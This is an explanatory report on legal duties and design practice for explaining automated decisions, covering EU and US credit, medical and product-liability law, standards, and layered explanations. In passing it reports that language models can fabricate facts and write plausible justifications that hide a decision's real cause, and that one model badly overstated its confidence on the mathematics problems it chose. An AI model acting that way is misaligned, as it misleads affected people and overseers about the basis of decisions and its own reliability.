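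In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator in Austria refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

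The company had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough.

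She appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the score the company had sent her showed very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company's explanation apparently described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other disclosures. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

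The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that requirement.

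Under this part of the ruling, a company cannot meet its duty by sending an applicant 40 pages of mathematics, and the applicant cannot insist on the full algorithm as the explanation. The court also held that a model's complexity does not release the company from its duty. The applicant must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used.

The CJEU suggested one way to do this but did not make it compulsory. The Vienna court could decide that an explanation is clear enough if it tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the company might say that the operator would have accepted her if her income had been €200 a month higher. Such a statement is called a counterfactual.

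CK could use her general right of access to obtain the profile that had actually led to the refusal, and the company would have to explain why it differed from the favourable one. An accurate description of the wrong calculation therefore doesn't satisfy the GDPR. In this report's terms, the court required faithfulness as well as plain language.

Trade secrets may still limit what an applicant sees, but the company can't decide that on its own. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR rules this out, because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

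The CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation also binds other national courts facing the same question, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Some of those courts had required much less. An appeal court in Amsterdam, for example, had held that companies need only disclose the weight of each factor across all cases, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026). That hardly seems enough now, because knowing that income usually counts for half of a score doesn't explain why a woman with a good income failed.

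The Frankfurt professors Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. Only the scoring company has the model, so only it can generate the counterfactuals, and there are usually many to choose from. If an applicant would have passed with either one fewer credit card or a different postcode, the company can mention only the card. That explanation would be true, and the applicant couldn't detect the omission. Langenbucher and Bauer also think that consumers lose something when they can't obtain the formula, since an expert could have interpreted it for them. They want a neutral body, probably a public one, to inspect models and write standardised explanations.

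Their worry about selective counterfactuals is well founded, and nothing in the ruling prevents the practice. The trade secrets procedure partly achieves their solution, because it lets an authority or a court see the protected information. But it applies only when a company claims secrecy, and only one case at a time. A company that readily supplies a convenient counterfactual may never face an inspection.

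### When a person makes the final decision

CK's right to an explanation depended on the decision being fully automated, but in mortgage lending a human underwriter usually makes the final decision. The right can still apply, because the CJEU ruled in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Dun & Bradstreet, which built CK's score, therefore had to give her the explanation, even though it was the mobile phone company that had refused her. A developer that only licenses software to a bank is normally not a controller, so the bank has to explain the decision.

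A newer law, the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, avoids the question for ordinary consumer loans. Whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and ask for a review.

This affects Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 in credit scoring. That is convincing for a car loan, but the directive excludes loans secured on a home, so our mortgage applicant can't use it. If the underwriter exercised real judgment, the applicant may also fall outside the GDPR right. Article 86 could then be her only right to an explanation, so the uncertainty over its starting date matters to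 her.

### Product liability: complexity can help the claimant

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires no explanations in advance, but it makes opaque products riskier to sell. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Manufacturers owe compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data, whether or not they were careless.

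Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends too much of a drug and a patient is injured. She has to prove that the software was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence, and to present it in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the software was defective.

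Even full disclosure may leave her unable to prove her case, because nobody can trace the recommendation through the model. Article 10 requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulties, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and has shown that what she needs to prove is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's characteristics, or how they make her case harder, before a court accepts that she has such difficulties. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

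Developers often say they can't explain an output because the system is too complex, and a court can treat that same complexity as a reason to shift the burden of proof onto them. The shift isn't automatic, because a patient who shows only that the software is opaque and that she fell ill hasn't shown that a defect is likely.

The directive also bears on design more directly, because a court considers a product's presentation, labelling and instructions when deciding whether it is defective. If the dosing software displayed "4.0" without a unit and a nurse read it as millilitres, the court might treat the display itself as the defect.

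The directive doesn't help the mortgage applicant, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss and its preamble says that discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability under it. The Commission proposed a companion law to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United States: reasons for a refusal

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards is not enough.

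Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal one because it looks strange. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to tell her, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and the commentary discourages giving more than four reasons. An American applicant therefore gets a short list of factors, while an applicant in CK's position should get some idea of how her own data led to the result.

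The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when that item didn't reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should check its status first. Withdrawing a circular makes little difference to the lender's basic duty, because the requirement to give specific reasons is in Regulation B, which the withdrawal of guidance cannot repeal.

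These credit rules place no duty on the company that built the model. They affect it through its customers, since a bank can't safely buy a model that doesn't provide reasons for denying credit. A bank that neglects this when it signs the contract has to produce the reasons another way, and is responsible if they are wrong.

US law gives developers of some medical software an incentive to make its recommendations understandable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but since 2016 federal law has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

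The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, describes the information a doctor would need for such a review, including the intended patients, the data the software requires, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer that ignores it risks having to go through device regulation. Unlike most of the other rules, the exemption gives developers a financial reason to make their products understandable. It also tempts them to claim that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, even if doctors with 40 patients to see won't do so.

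### What the technical standards let an assessor check

Standards could specify what the laws leave out, such as how to tell whether a system is "sufficiently transparent". So far they mostly provide vocabulary and checklists.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in 2025, describes what different groups want from explanations and the methods available for meeting those objectives across a system's life. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. An assessor can use this one to check whether a developer worked out who needed an explanation and chose a suitable method, but it sets no threshold for passing.

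ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a full international standard, but its subject is narrower. It is a taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of information that someone might disclose about an AI system, its context, its model and its data. It is useful for spotting gaps, such as when a developer describes the model at length but omits where the training data came from. But a company could supply every item on the list in language that no underwriter understands.

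IEEE 7001, approved in 2021, comes closest to a test of transparency. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, levels 1 and 2 involve documentation and interactive training material. At level 3, the user can get a brief explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains its behavior continuously and adapts the explanations to what the user needs to know.

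An assessor can check fairly easily whether a product has these features. But IEEE 7001 doesn't specify which level a credit model needs, so the buyer or regulator has to choose one. A higher level isn't always better for the person using the system. An underwriter with four minutes per file may do better with one accurate line than with continuous explanations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. It is a report and not a standard, and nobody can be certified against it. Under its four principles, a system should:

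1. supply evidence or reasons for its outputs
2. make them understandable to the intended audience
3. ensure that the explanation correctly reflects how it reached the output
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output

The second and third principles are worth assessing separately. CK's first explanation was reasonably easy to understand but apparently described the wrong calculation, so it would have met the second principle and failed the third. NIST sets no threshold for either.

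The European drafts matter most for anyone preparing for the AI Act. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the Act. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. The committee has also worked on a European version of ISO/IEC 12792. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. None of the international documents has that effect by itself.

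These standards are late, and the preamble to the Omnibus gives their delay as one of the reasons for moving the deadlines. A developer that can't wait for them has to choose its own methods. Under Article 17 of the AI Act, a provider that doesn't fully apply the relevant standards must document how it will meet the requirements instead. An assessor working now should ask for that document and be suspicious of a certificate that names a standard but not the level or test the product met.

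None of the four published documents sets a pass mark such as "nine out of ten underwriters interpret the score correctly", so an organisation that wants one has to set its own.

### The party that must explain and the party that holds the evidence

Most of these laws make the deployer answer to the affected person, but the deployer often lacks the information to answer honestly. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026 by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at identifying the responsible organisation, but reconstructing how the decision came about is harder.

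They describe a decision as the product of a chain that includes models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different companies. A company that connects an AI service to its own systems often records what it sent and what came back, but it may not record the model version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. If a supplier then updates the model, it can become impossible to establish which configuration rejected a particular applicant.

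The evidence in CK's case was also split between two companies. Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had calculated her score, and the phone operator knew how it had used that score. Langenbucher and Bauer assume that the operator applied a fixed cut-off. The operator's use of the score wasn't before the court, but the counterfactual the judges suggested may require information from both companies. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK that a higher income would have raised her score by 30 points, but only someone who knows the cut-off could tell her whether 30 points would have got her the phone.

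The AI Act will help with some of this by requiring high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and developers to retain the logs under their control for at least six months. But under the Act, the logs are meant to help detect risks, support the developer's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Explaining an individual decision to a person isn't among these purposes, so a log could serve all three and still omit the prompt. Six months is also short, because if an applicant first hears of a problem when a second bank refuses her a year later, the evidence may be gone, unless financial law required the bank or developer to keep it longer.

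Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. This may be the Omnibus's most valuable change for the software company behind the lending assistant, which has limited leverage over the AI company. However, the duty starts only in December 2027, like the others for high-risk systems, and it helps the software company more than the bank.

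Until then, the bank has to rely on its contracts. These should require someone to record the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and thresholds for every decision, and to keep them for as long as an applicant can bring a claim. A contractual promise of "reasonable assistance with explanations" will be of little use without these records.

### Justification in place of explanation

A more radical response is that the law has required the wrong thing. Górski argues that technical explanations often amount to "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper but the consumer learns nothing useful. Developers created most explanation methods for their own purposes, such as finding errors in a model. Górski and a colleague showed lawyers texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence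 and chains of argument, weren't sure what to make of them.

Górski's alternative relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but the written judgment has to show that the facts and the law support it. He would read the existing right to an explanation broadly, so that it includes this kind of justification. The bank would set out the facts of the application, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the reasoning that leads from them to a refusal.

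He also compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. A Polish court usually follows an expert's opinion, but it can't give "the expert decided" as its reason. By the same logic, a bank shouldn't be able to give "the credit bureau's score was too low" as its only explanation. This is a strong point, and it fits the American rule that a failing score is not a sufficient reason.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what a duty to justify might prevent. Officials treated families as suspect because of automated risk assessments that contributed to discrimination, and could offer little justification beyond the computer's output. If they had been required to record which rule each family had broken and the evidence for it, they might have dropped many of the accusations at that stage.

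But a sound justification can have nothing to do with the real cause of the decision. Suppose a model rejects an applicant largely because of her postcode, which in her city is closely linked to ethnicity. Her debts are also fairly high. The bank could write her a letter that justifies the rejection by her debts, citing its lending policy and the relevant law, while approving people with the same debts in other neighbourhoods. She could dispute what the letter says about her debts, but it would draw her attention away from her best argument, which concerns her postcode.

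One of Górski's own examples supports this. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the COMPAS score used in sentencing, the court accepted the method's secrecy because the sentence had a separate rationale. The defendant got a justification but never found out how the score worked or how much it had affected the sentence.

The risk grows if a language model writes the letter. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to reduce errors. He acknowledges that such models can invent facts. Even when every fact is right, they are very good at writing plausible justifications for decisions that have already been made, including bad ones.

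The CJEU's phrase about the principles "actually applied" is the best safeguard here, and a broader reading of the right should keep it. In a refusal letter, the bank would then have to show that it was entitled to refuse and identify the facts that actually produced the refusal. The bank can show that it was entitled to refuse because it knows its lending rules and the law, but to identify those facts it needs information from whoever built the model.

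## Deciding who needs to know what, and building the layers

A developer could hand over everything it knows about a model and still leave its customers confused. Test reports, error tables and notes on training data can fill hundreds of pages, and an underwriter with four minutes per file won't read them. The usual remedy is a layered explanation, which puts a short, plain answer first and more detail underneath. The hard part is choosing what goes in the short answer, because many readers read nothing else.

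### Five steps

The choice is easier if the developer works in this order:

1. List the readers, including people who never touch the system, such as a loan applicant.
2. Name the decision each reader has to make. "Understand the score" isn't a decision, but "approve, refuse or ask for more documents" is.
3. Write down what each reader must know to make that decision, and the mistake they would probably make without it.
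4. Assign each item to a layer. Whatever the reader needs every time goes first. Occasional needs go one step down, and material for checking or challenging the system goes below that.
5. Set a rule for what may never appear only in a lower layer.

One way to apply the rule in step 5 is to imagine a reader who stops after the first layer. If information in a later layer would have changed her decision, that information is in the wrong place.

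For step 1, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful starting list of readers: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Operators typically know a lot about their field and little about AI, while subjects often know little about either. But the paper also warns that two operators, such as a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor, may need different things, so step 2 is to ask about decisions rather than job titles.

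A worked example from Dhar and her co-authors shows how easily a reader can be overlooked. A hospital model predicts whether a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. They choose the clinician as the reader and settle on a ranked bar chart of the factors behind the prediction, then criticise this choice because it leaves out the patient. They describe a wider pattern in which developers get detailed explanations and the people affected get vague ones.

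Layering can make that pattern worse if the patient receives only the top layer. The layers should determine what she reads first, but she should be able to read the rest unless privacy or a genuine trade secret prevents it.

### Six kinds of content

Two British bodies have produced guidance that helps with step 3. One is the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, which enforces data protection law. The other is a national research institute for AI and data science. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* lists six types of explanation, each with a part about the individual case and a part about how people built and run the system. For a mortgage applicant, they might cover the following:

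| Type | About her case | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Which facts led to the result | Why the developer chose this kind of model, and how it obtains reasons from it |
| Responsibility | Whom to contact for a human review | Who answers for each stage, including outside suppliers |
| Data | Which of her data the bank used, and from where | What records the developer trained the model on, and how it checked them |
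| Fairness | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity would get the same result | What tests for bias the developer ran |
| Safety and performance | How uncertain the result is | How accurate and reliable the model proved in testing |
| Impact | What the result means for her | What effects the bank considered before using the system |

The bank can write most of the middle column, but it needs the developer's help with much of the last. The ICO suggests that organisations buying a system ask the vendor about these matters.

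This is a checklist of content, and nobody needs all twelve cells at once. Some of the guidance would suit an auditor better than an applicant. For example, the Turing Institute suggests that the system's interface could include a confusion matrix (a table that counts right and wrong results for each class) and help in reading it. In a refusal letter, that table would take up space needed for the reasons and a phone number.

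The guidance is more helpful on timing. An impact explanation often works best before the decision, when a person can still ask questions or prepare for the result.

The ICO also wants organisations to make clear to staff and affected people that tools for explaining opaque models never explain them fully. A general disclaimer probably won't achieve much. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a note saying that glucose mattered most for one patient but not necessarily for everybody. Such a note helps to prevent a specific misreading, but it works only if the reader understands it, and nobody can list everything an explanation leaves open. The developer should therefore warn against the probable mistakes it wrote down in step 3.

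### What people do with layers

Layering is older than the current debate about AI. In the early 2000s the law firm Hunton & Williams popularised layered privacy notices, in which a one-screen overview with standard headings links to the full policy. By 2005, companies including Microsoft and IBM were using them.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2008) tested layered privacy notices in a study of 749 internet users. Each person answered questions about one company's policy in one format. People with layered notices tended to answer faster but were less accurate on topics missing from the short layer.

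One question was whether the website used cookies, and the answer was always yes. Among people who read IBM's ordinary policy, 86% answered correctly, compared with 69% of those who had the layered version. The only thing its short layer mentioned about cookies was that visitors could turn them off in their browser. Readers had to infer that the site used cookies or open the full policy, and few seem to have opened it.

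Another question was whether the company provided a link for leaving its mailing list. Only 18% answered correctly with Microsoft's layered notice, worse than guessing among the three possible answers. With a layered notice that the researchers had written for the publisher O'Reilly, 92% did. How well the format works evidently depends on what the first layer contains. If the maker of a credit model mentions on page 30 of the manual that it never tested the model on self-employed people, underwriters will keep using it to score them.

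Software designers have a similar technique called progressive disclosure. Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, defines it as showing people only the most important options at first and specialised ones on request. He writes that four decades of evidence support it, and that beginners learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need one extra click. He thinks AI answers and long-running agents need it even more than settings screens do. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) recommends much the same for long chatbot answers, adding that the optional material should deepen the current task rather than introduce new ones.

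The evidence from menus applies only partly here, because a person who never opens the list of a medical test's weaknesses could lose her sight, while overlooking the advanced print settings does very little harm.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied what happens when the hidden material is an explanation. They built a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was, using 600 words it had learned to associate with mood. One version showed only an overall gauge. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use.

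A simple first layer can make a system look more capable than it is. Some of those who chose the plain gauge found the colours distracting, but about a quarter preferred it because they wrongly thought it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions ran on the same model, which looked only at individual words.

In a second study, with 12 students, some saw the coloured words only after clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Four of the 12 thought the gauge and the words didn't match. One had written a passage with more green words than red, yet the gauge showed a slightly negative mood. This student was counting words, but the model weighted some much more heavily than others, so "upset" could outweigh several mildly cheerful words. The layers were consistent, but nothing on the screen explained how the words produced the rating. One sentence about the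 weights would probably have prevented the confusion.

Springer and Whittaker propose adding detail with each click: first the overall rating, then a sentence on how the program works, then the few words that mattered most, then all the words, and finally the data and the model. They didn't test this full sequence. They also suggest that users may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides possible errors while they get used to the system. Hiding errors may be harmless in a mood meter, but it would be dangerous in a credit model or a medical test, where the reader has to decide whether to believe the first result.

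More recent studies differ on how much people want to read. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 participants preferred detailed descriptions of a system's training data, even though these took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure didn't effectively reduce that effort, although it made people feel they had learned more. By contrast, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that workers "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", especially when they are exhausted. One expert in that study complained of explanation tools that show 30 plots at once.

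Both findings can be true, because people who volunteer for a study on explanations have time to read them and a nurse at the end of a double shift doesn't. The first layer has to be usable by that nurse, and the lower layers can be as detailed as anyone wants.

Fixed layers can't anticipate every question, so some researchers would let people question the system in a chat. A doctor might ask why the system graded an eye 2 rather than 1, or whether a sharper photo would change the result. *ProfileXAI* (2025) describes a system that combines a chat with separate explanations for machine-learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. It also mentions an earlier tool, TalkToModel, which most clinicians and machine-learning professionals preferred to conventional dashboards. Their preference doesn't show that they understood more. A chat also can't replace a good first layer, because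 a nurse who doesn't know that the system works badly on older patients won't think to ask about it.

### The layers of an eye-screening tool

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) devised a screening tool for it as the scenario for an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*. In the scenario, a nurse or trained volunteer visits people at home or in a mobile clinic and photographs their eyes with a smartphone and a special lens. A model then uses the photo and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

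The test results and wording below are invented to illustrate the five steps. Suppose the developer tested the tool on 2,000 people with diabetes, 300 of whom had serious eye disease. The tool flagged 270 of those 300 and also flagged 170 of the other 1,700.

| Reader | Decision | First layer | Lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Refer, retake the photo or send the patient home | What to do and how soon | The photo, the grade, help with taking pictures |
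| Patient | Whether to go to the eye clinic | What the program found, what to do, whom to call | What the exam involves, which data the tool used, how to complain |
| Doctor | How soon to examine the patient, and for what | Grade for each eye, how reliable that grade is, what the tool didn't consider | The areas of the photo that affected the grade, the model version |
| Auditor | Whether the tool is safe to use, and on whom | Missed cases and false alarms, overall and by group | Full test data, and every screen and letter the other readers get |

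The nurse is standing in someone's kitchen with the phone in her hand. After a grade of 2 in the left eye, her screen could read:

> Refer to the eye clinic within 4 weeks. The left eye shows signs of diabetic eye disease. This is a screening result and may be wrong. About 4 in 10 people with this result do not have serious disease. If the patient has suddenly lost vision, send them to hospital today, whatever this screen shows.

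The figure comes from the test, in which the tool flagged 440 people and 170 of them, or 39%, didn't have serious disease. The screen leaves out the grade because the nurse doesn't need it to refer the patient, and she might read "2 out of 4" as a mild problem that can wait. If the photo is too dark to grade, the screen should tell her to retake it, and to refer the patient if the second attempt fails too. Otherwise she might mistake a missing result for a good one.

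The patient may never see the phone, so she needs a letter:

> The photo of your left eye shows signs of damage from diabetes. You may not notice any change in your sight yet. Please go to the eye clinic within 4 weeks, because early treatment can protect your sight. A computer program checked your photo, and it can be wrong. Of every 10 people who get this letter, about 6 have serious eye disease and 4 do not. Only an eye exam can show whether you have it. Call Hill Street Clinic to ask a question or to have a person check the photo.

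The doctor who receives the referral needs more about the result and no advice about what to do with it:

> The program graded the left eye 2 out of 4 and the right eye 0. In tests, specialists gave a different grade to about a third of the eyes that the program graded 2. The program used the photo, age and gender, but not blood sugar, blood pressure or earlier eye exams.

The auditor's first page should show that the tool missed 10% of the people with serious disease (30 of 300). It should break that figure down by age, gender and type of phone, and list what has changed since the last version.

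A patient the tool did not flag needs a different figure based on the same 30 people. The tool cleared 1,560 people in the test, including those 30, so about 2 in 100 people with a clear result have serious disease anyway. The auditor wants to know how many sick people the tool misses, and the patient wants to know whether she might be one of them. The tool is also "90% accurate" here, but telling them that would not answer either question.

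For this tool, the rule in step 5 could list four things that must always be in the first layer for the nurse and the patient:

- what to do next
- the fact that a program produced the result and may be wrong
- any known weakness that applies to this particular patient
- a way to reach a person who is responsible

The third item means the first layer can't be the same for everyone. Suppose the auditor's breakdown shows that the tool misses a quarter of serious cases in people over 75. This can stay in the lower layers for a patient of 40, but if a patient of 80 gets a clear result, it has to appear on the nurse's screen and in the letter, since it might be a reason to refer her anyway.

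All these texts should draw on a single record of the result. If the clinic extends its deadline to six weeks and someone updates only the letter, the nurse and the patient will get different instructions. The developer can write most of the text, but only the clinic knows its phone number and how soon it can see people. A careful developer would block the app from screening anyone until the clinic has entered both.

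### What 124 students produced

Abba Omar and colleagues, most of them at Yale and Carnegie Mellon, gave this task to 124 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning. Most of the students had some experience as software engineers or data scientists. Each had about eight hours to build web pages explaining the tool in general and two individual results to an audience they chose.

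The students worked under one of six versions of a policy. Three versions were a single sentence, adapted from a White House document, that called for clear and accessible explanations. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, including non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. In each group of three, one version gave no purpose, one gave the purpose as preserving people's dignity, and one gave it as helping humans and AI work together.

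The researchers then checked the results against nine of the requirements. Of the students, 82% reported the model's accuracy and 68% explained individual results in a way that a machine-learning expert could follow. Only 2% gave explanations that were clear and accessible to the people who would use the tool or receive its results.

Nearly everybody included a picture of the eye with the influential areas marked, often without explaining how to read it. Most also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two sets of grades agree. One student printed the numerical contributions of the pixels in the top row of the photo. Although 81% named medical professionals as their readers and 48% named patients, over half gave the same explanation to two or more groups. Some included a table showing that the model was less reliable for certain patients but never told the nurse to take extra care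 with them. Most didn't mention that grade 2 was the least reliable.

The detailed policy barely helped with clarity. It did make students more likely to disclose the tool's limitations and explain how to report problems, though many still didn't. Spelling out a required item seems to work better than demanding a quality such as clarity, but it doesn't always work. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the tool, even though the opening sentence of every version required it.

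The students were also poor judges of their own work. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with only two. Nobody offered a credible check of the reading level. One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about real companies. The participants were students doing homework, with no training in eye disease and no nurses or patients to talk to. Their grade depended on discussing whether they had complied, not on complying. Their lectures had focused on technical explanation methods, which probably encouraged them to use those methods. The researchers judged the clarity themselves and acknowledge that they may have been harsher than patients and health workers would be. A medical device company could also assign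 a clinical writer to the work.

So the 2% is not an estimate of how often companies fail. The result still counts against a duty that only tells developers to be clear, because these students were told to be clear and most believed they had been. The student who complained about documentation has a point if an employer leaves the writing to its engineers. But a legal duty would fall on the company, which can hire someone who writes well.

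The researchers recommend better training for developers, including practice with real or simulated users, and more guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. A regulator could also require what the five steps produce: the list of readers, the decision each one makes, the text each one sees first, and the results of testing that text on such readers. An inspector can check whether those documents exist and match the product. The experiment didn't test whether such a requirement would produce clearer explanations, but it would at least make it harder for developers to write one page for everybody without noticing.

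### Letting a language model write the versions

Writing separate texts for four readers takes time. A language model can produce them in seconds, but they may not differ in the right way. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People then guessed the intended reader of each answer and were right about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a smaller set of explanations that the researchers had picked from the web by hand. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be for high school readers, whatever the instruction. In a second study, people rated GPT-4's answers as 20% less suited to their needs, on average, than the hand-picked ones.

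The GPT-4 version in that study dates from 2023, and current models write much better, but the problem hasn't obviously disappeared. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model explained automated task plans to different kinds of reader. In a construction example, evaluators identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time, and only 36.7% of the time when the text was for non-experts. These figures measure whether evaluators could recognise the intended reader, not whether that reader would understand the text, so they can't settle whether tailoring helps. They do show that a developer can't assume a text suits patients just because the prompt asked for one that does.

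Accuracy is a separate concern. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines language models that put visual explanations into words, and suggests that they may help most when the reader is far from understanding the original. It also identifies two places where errors can arise: in how the picture represents the model being explained, and in how the language model describes the picture. With the eye-screening tool, a marked area might be a reflection from the lens, which the language model then describes to the patient as bleeding. The language model could also describe the same mark differently to the nurse and the doctor if it writes their texts separately.

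A developer can limit this risk by keeping the language model out of the first layer. People would write the sentences about what to do next, how often the tool is wrong and whom to call, then test them with patients and nurses and fix the wording. The software would fill in only the figures and dates from the shared record. The language model could translate, simplify or answer questions about the lower layers, where a badly worded sentence is less likely to lead to someone losing their sight.

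## Stating how sure the system is

The line on the nurse's screen, "About 4 in 10 people with this result do not have serious disease", comes from counting test cases. Many products instead show a figure the model produced, such as "87% confident". That figure can be badly wrong, so the developer has to compare it with real outcomes before deciding how to show it.

### Checking the figures against outcomes

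In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. It attached a probability to each and worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems that were badly worded or already solved. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. That is an impressive result in mathematics, but the model's stated probabilities added up to about 54 solutions.

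The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the forecasts into bands, compares the average forecast in each band with the share that came true, and weights each gap by the number of cases:

ECE = sum over all bands of (cases in the band / all cases) × |average stated probability − share that came true|

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap in points | Gap × share of problems |
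|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to about 51 points, whereas perfect calibration would give zero. The gap is probably larger than it would be on problems someone else picked, because a model that picks problems by its own forecasts tends to pick those where its forecast was too high.

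The forecasts still had some use. When one solved and one unsolved problem were paired at random, the solved one had the higher forecast probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to judge whether trying any of them was worth the money.

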